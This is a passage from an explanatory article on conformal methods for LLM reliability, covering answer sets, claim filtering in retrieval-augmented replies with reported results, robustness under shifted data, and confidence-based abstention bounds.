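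Hu and colleagues' method samples answers, groups them by meaning, and keeps those whose groups are large enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the samples contain no right answer. If the selection loses the right answers in at most a share $\alpha$ of the remaining cases, the final set misses with probability at most $p + \alpha$. With 20 samples and the strict rule, an overall target of 90% therefore leaves only 2.4 percentage points for selection errors. To set the cutoff, they score the reference answer to each held-out question, even if the model never sampled it. The selection guarantee assumes that these scores behave like those of right answers the model does sample, which exchangeable questions alone don't ensure.

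### Removing doubtful claims

Long replies usually mix true and false statements. Conformal factuality breaks a reply into separate claims, scores each one by how well the evidence supports it, and keeps only those that score above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, the developer finds the highest score of any false claim in each held-out reply and takes a quantile of these scores. With a 90% target, at least 90% of the filtered replies contain no false claims.

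Under this guarantee, an empty reply counts as free of false claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, which searched Wikipedia before answering. The table shows the share of replies with at least one claim left, the share of claims kept, and the share of nonempty replies in which the evidence supported every claim.

| Target | Natural Questions: nonempty | Claims kept | Fully supported | TriviaQA: nonempty | Claims kept | Fully supported |
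|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% | 78% | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the target was for 95% of replies to contain no unsupported claims. About 98% met this requirement, but most of those were empty. Only 17% of all replies had any content left, and 11% of those still contained an unsupported claim.

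The experiment may overstate how much content the method removes, because each cutoff came from only 30 held-out questions. At a target of 95%, the formula selects the largest of the 30 scores, so a single convincing false claim can leave most replies empty. Rehman and Yeh also had each model family check its own claims, so "supported" means the model judged the evidence sufficient.

A weak score is another reason for the losses. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an earlier experiment with Llama 3.1 8B in which raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of claims kept from 67% to 11%. But the share of kept claims that the evidence supported fell slightly, from 90% to 87%, so the stricter filter met its target only by leaving fewer claims in each reply.

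Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the held-out replies differ from the new ones. They set the cutoff using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims written by Qwen3-4B. The share of replies without false claims could fall below the target, especially on math problems. It also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including enough such false claims in the held-out data restored the guarantee but left many more replies empty. Small networks trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as much larger language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

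### Declining to answer

A system can also control its errors by answering only when its confidence is high enough. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes conformal abstention as controlling the error rate among the questions the system answers. The paper's own method learns from partial feedback, while the system is in use, when to abstain.

If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all questions and the allowed error rate is $\alpha$, it must decline at least

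$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them, according to a result that *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) credits to Kotte. The bound follows from counting. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of the answers given must be right, and the model has only $1-\mu$ right answers to give, so it can answer at most $(1-\mu)/(1-\alpha)$ of the questions.

Qwen was wrong on 44% of Mariya's English questions. Even a perfect rule for choosing which questions to answer would have to decline 38% of them to bring the error rate on the rest down to 10%. Mariya ranked the questions by the gap between the probabilities of Qwen's top two options. With this measure of confidence, Qwen had to decline about 80% of the questions, and its error rate on the most confident 20% was 9.8%.

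Some questions have no right answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that confidence in the answer doesn't reliably identify them. A threshold on confidence alone had to be so strict to keep these questions out that the system could answer only 12% to 31% of the questions it would have gotten right, and for one 14-billion-weight model no threshold met the requirements. The paper proposes adding a second score for whether the question is answerable, and replying only if both scores are high enough.
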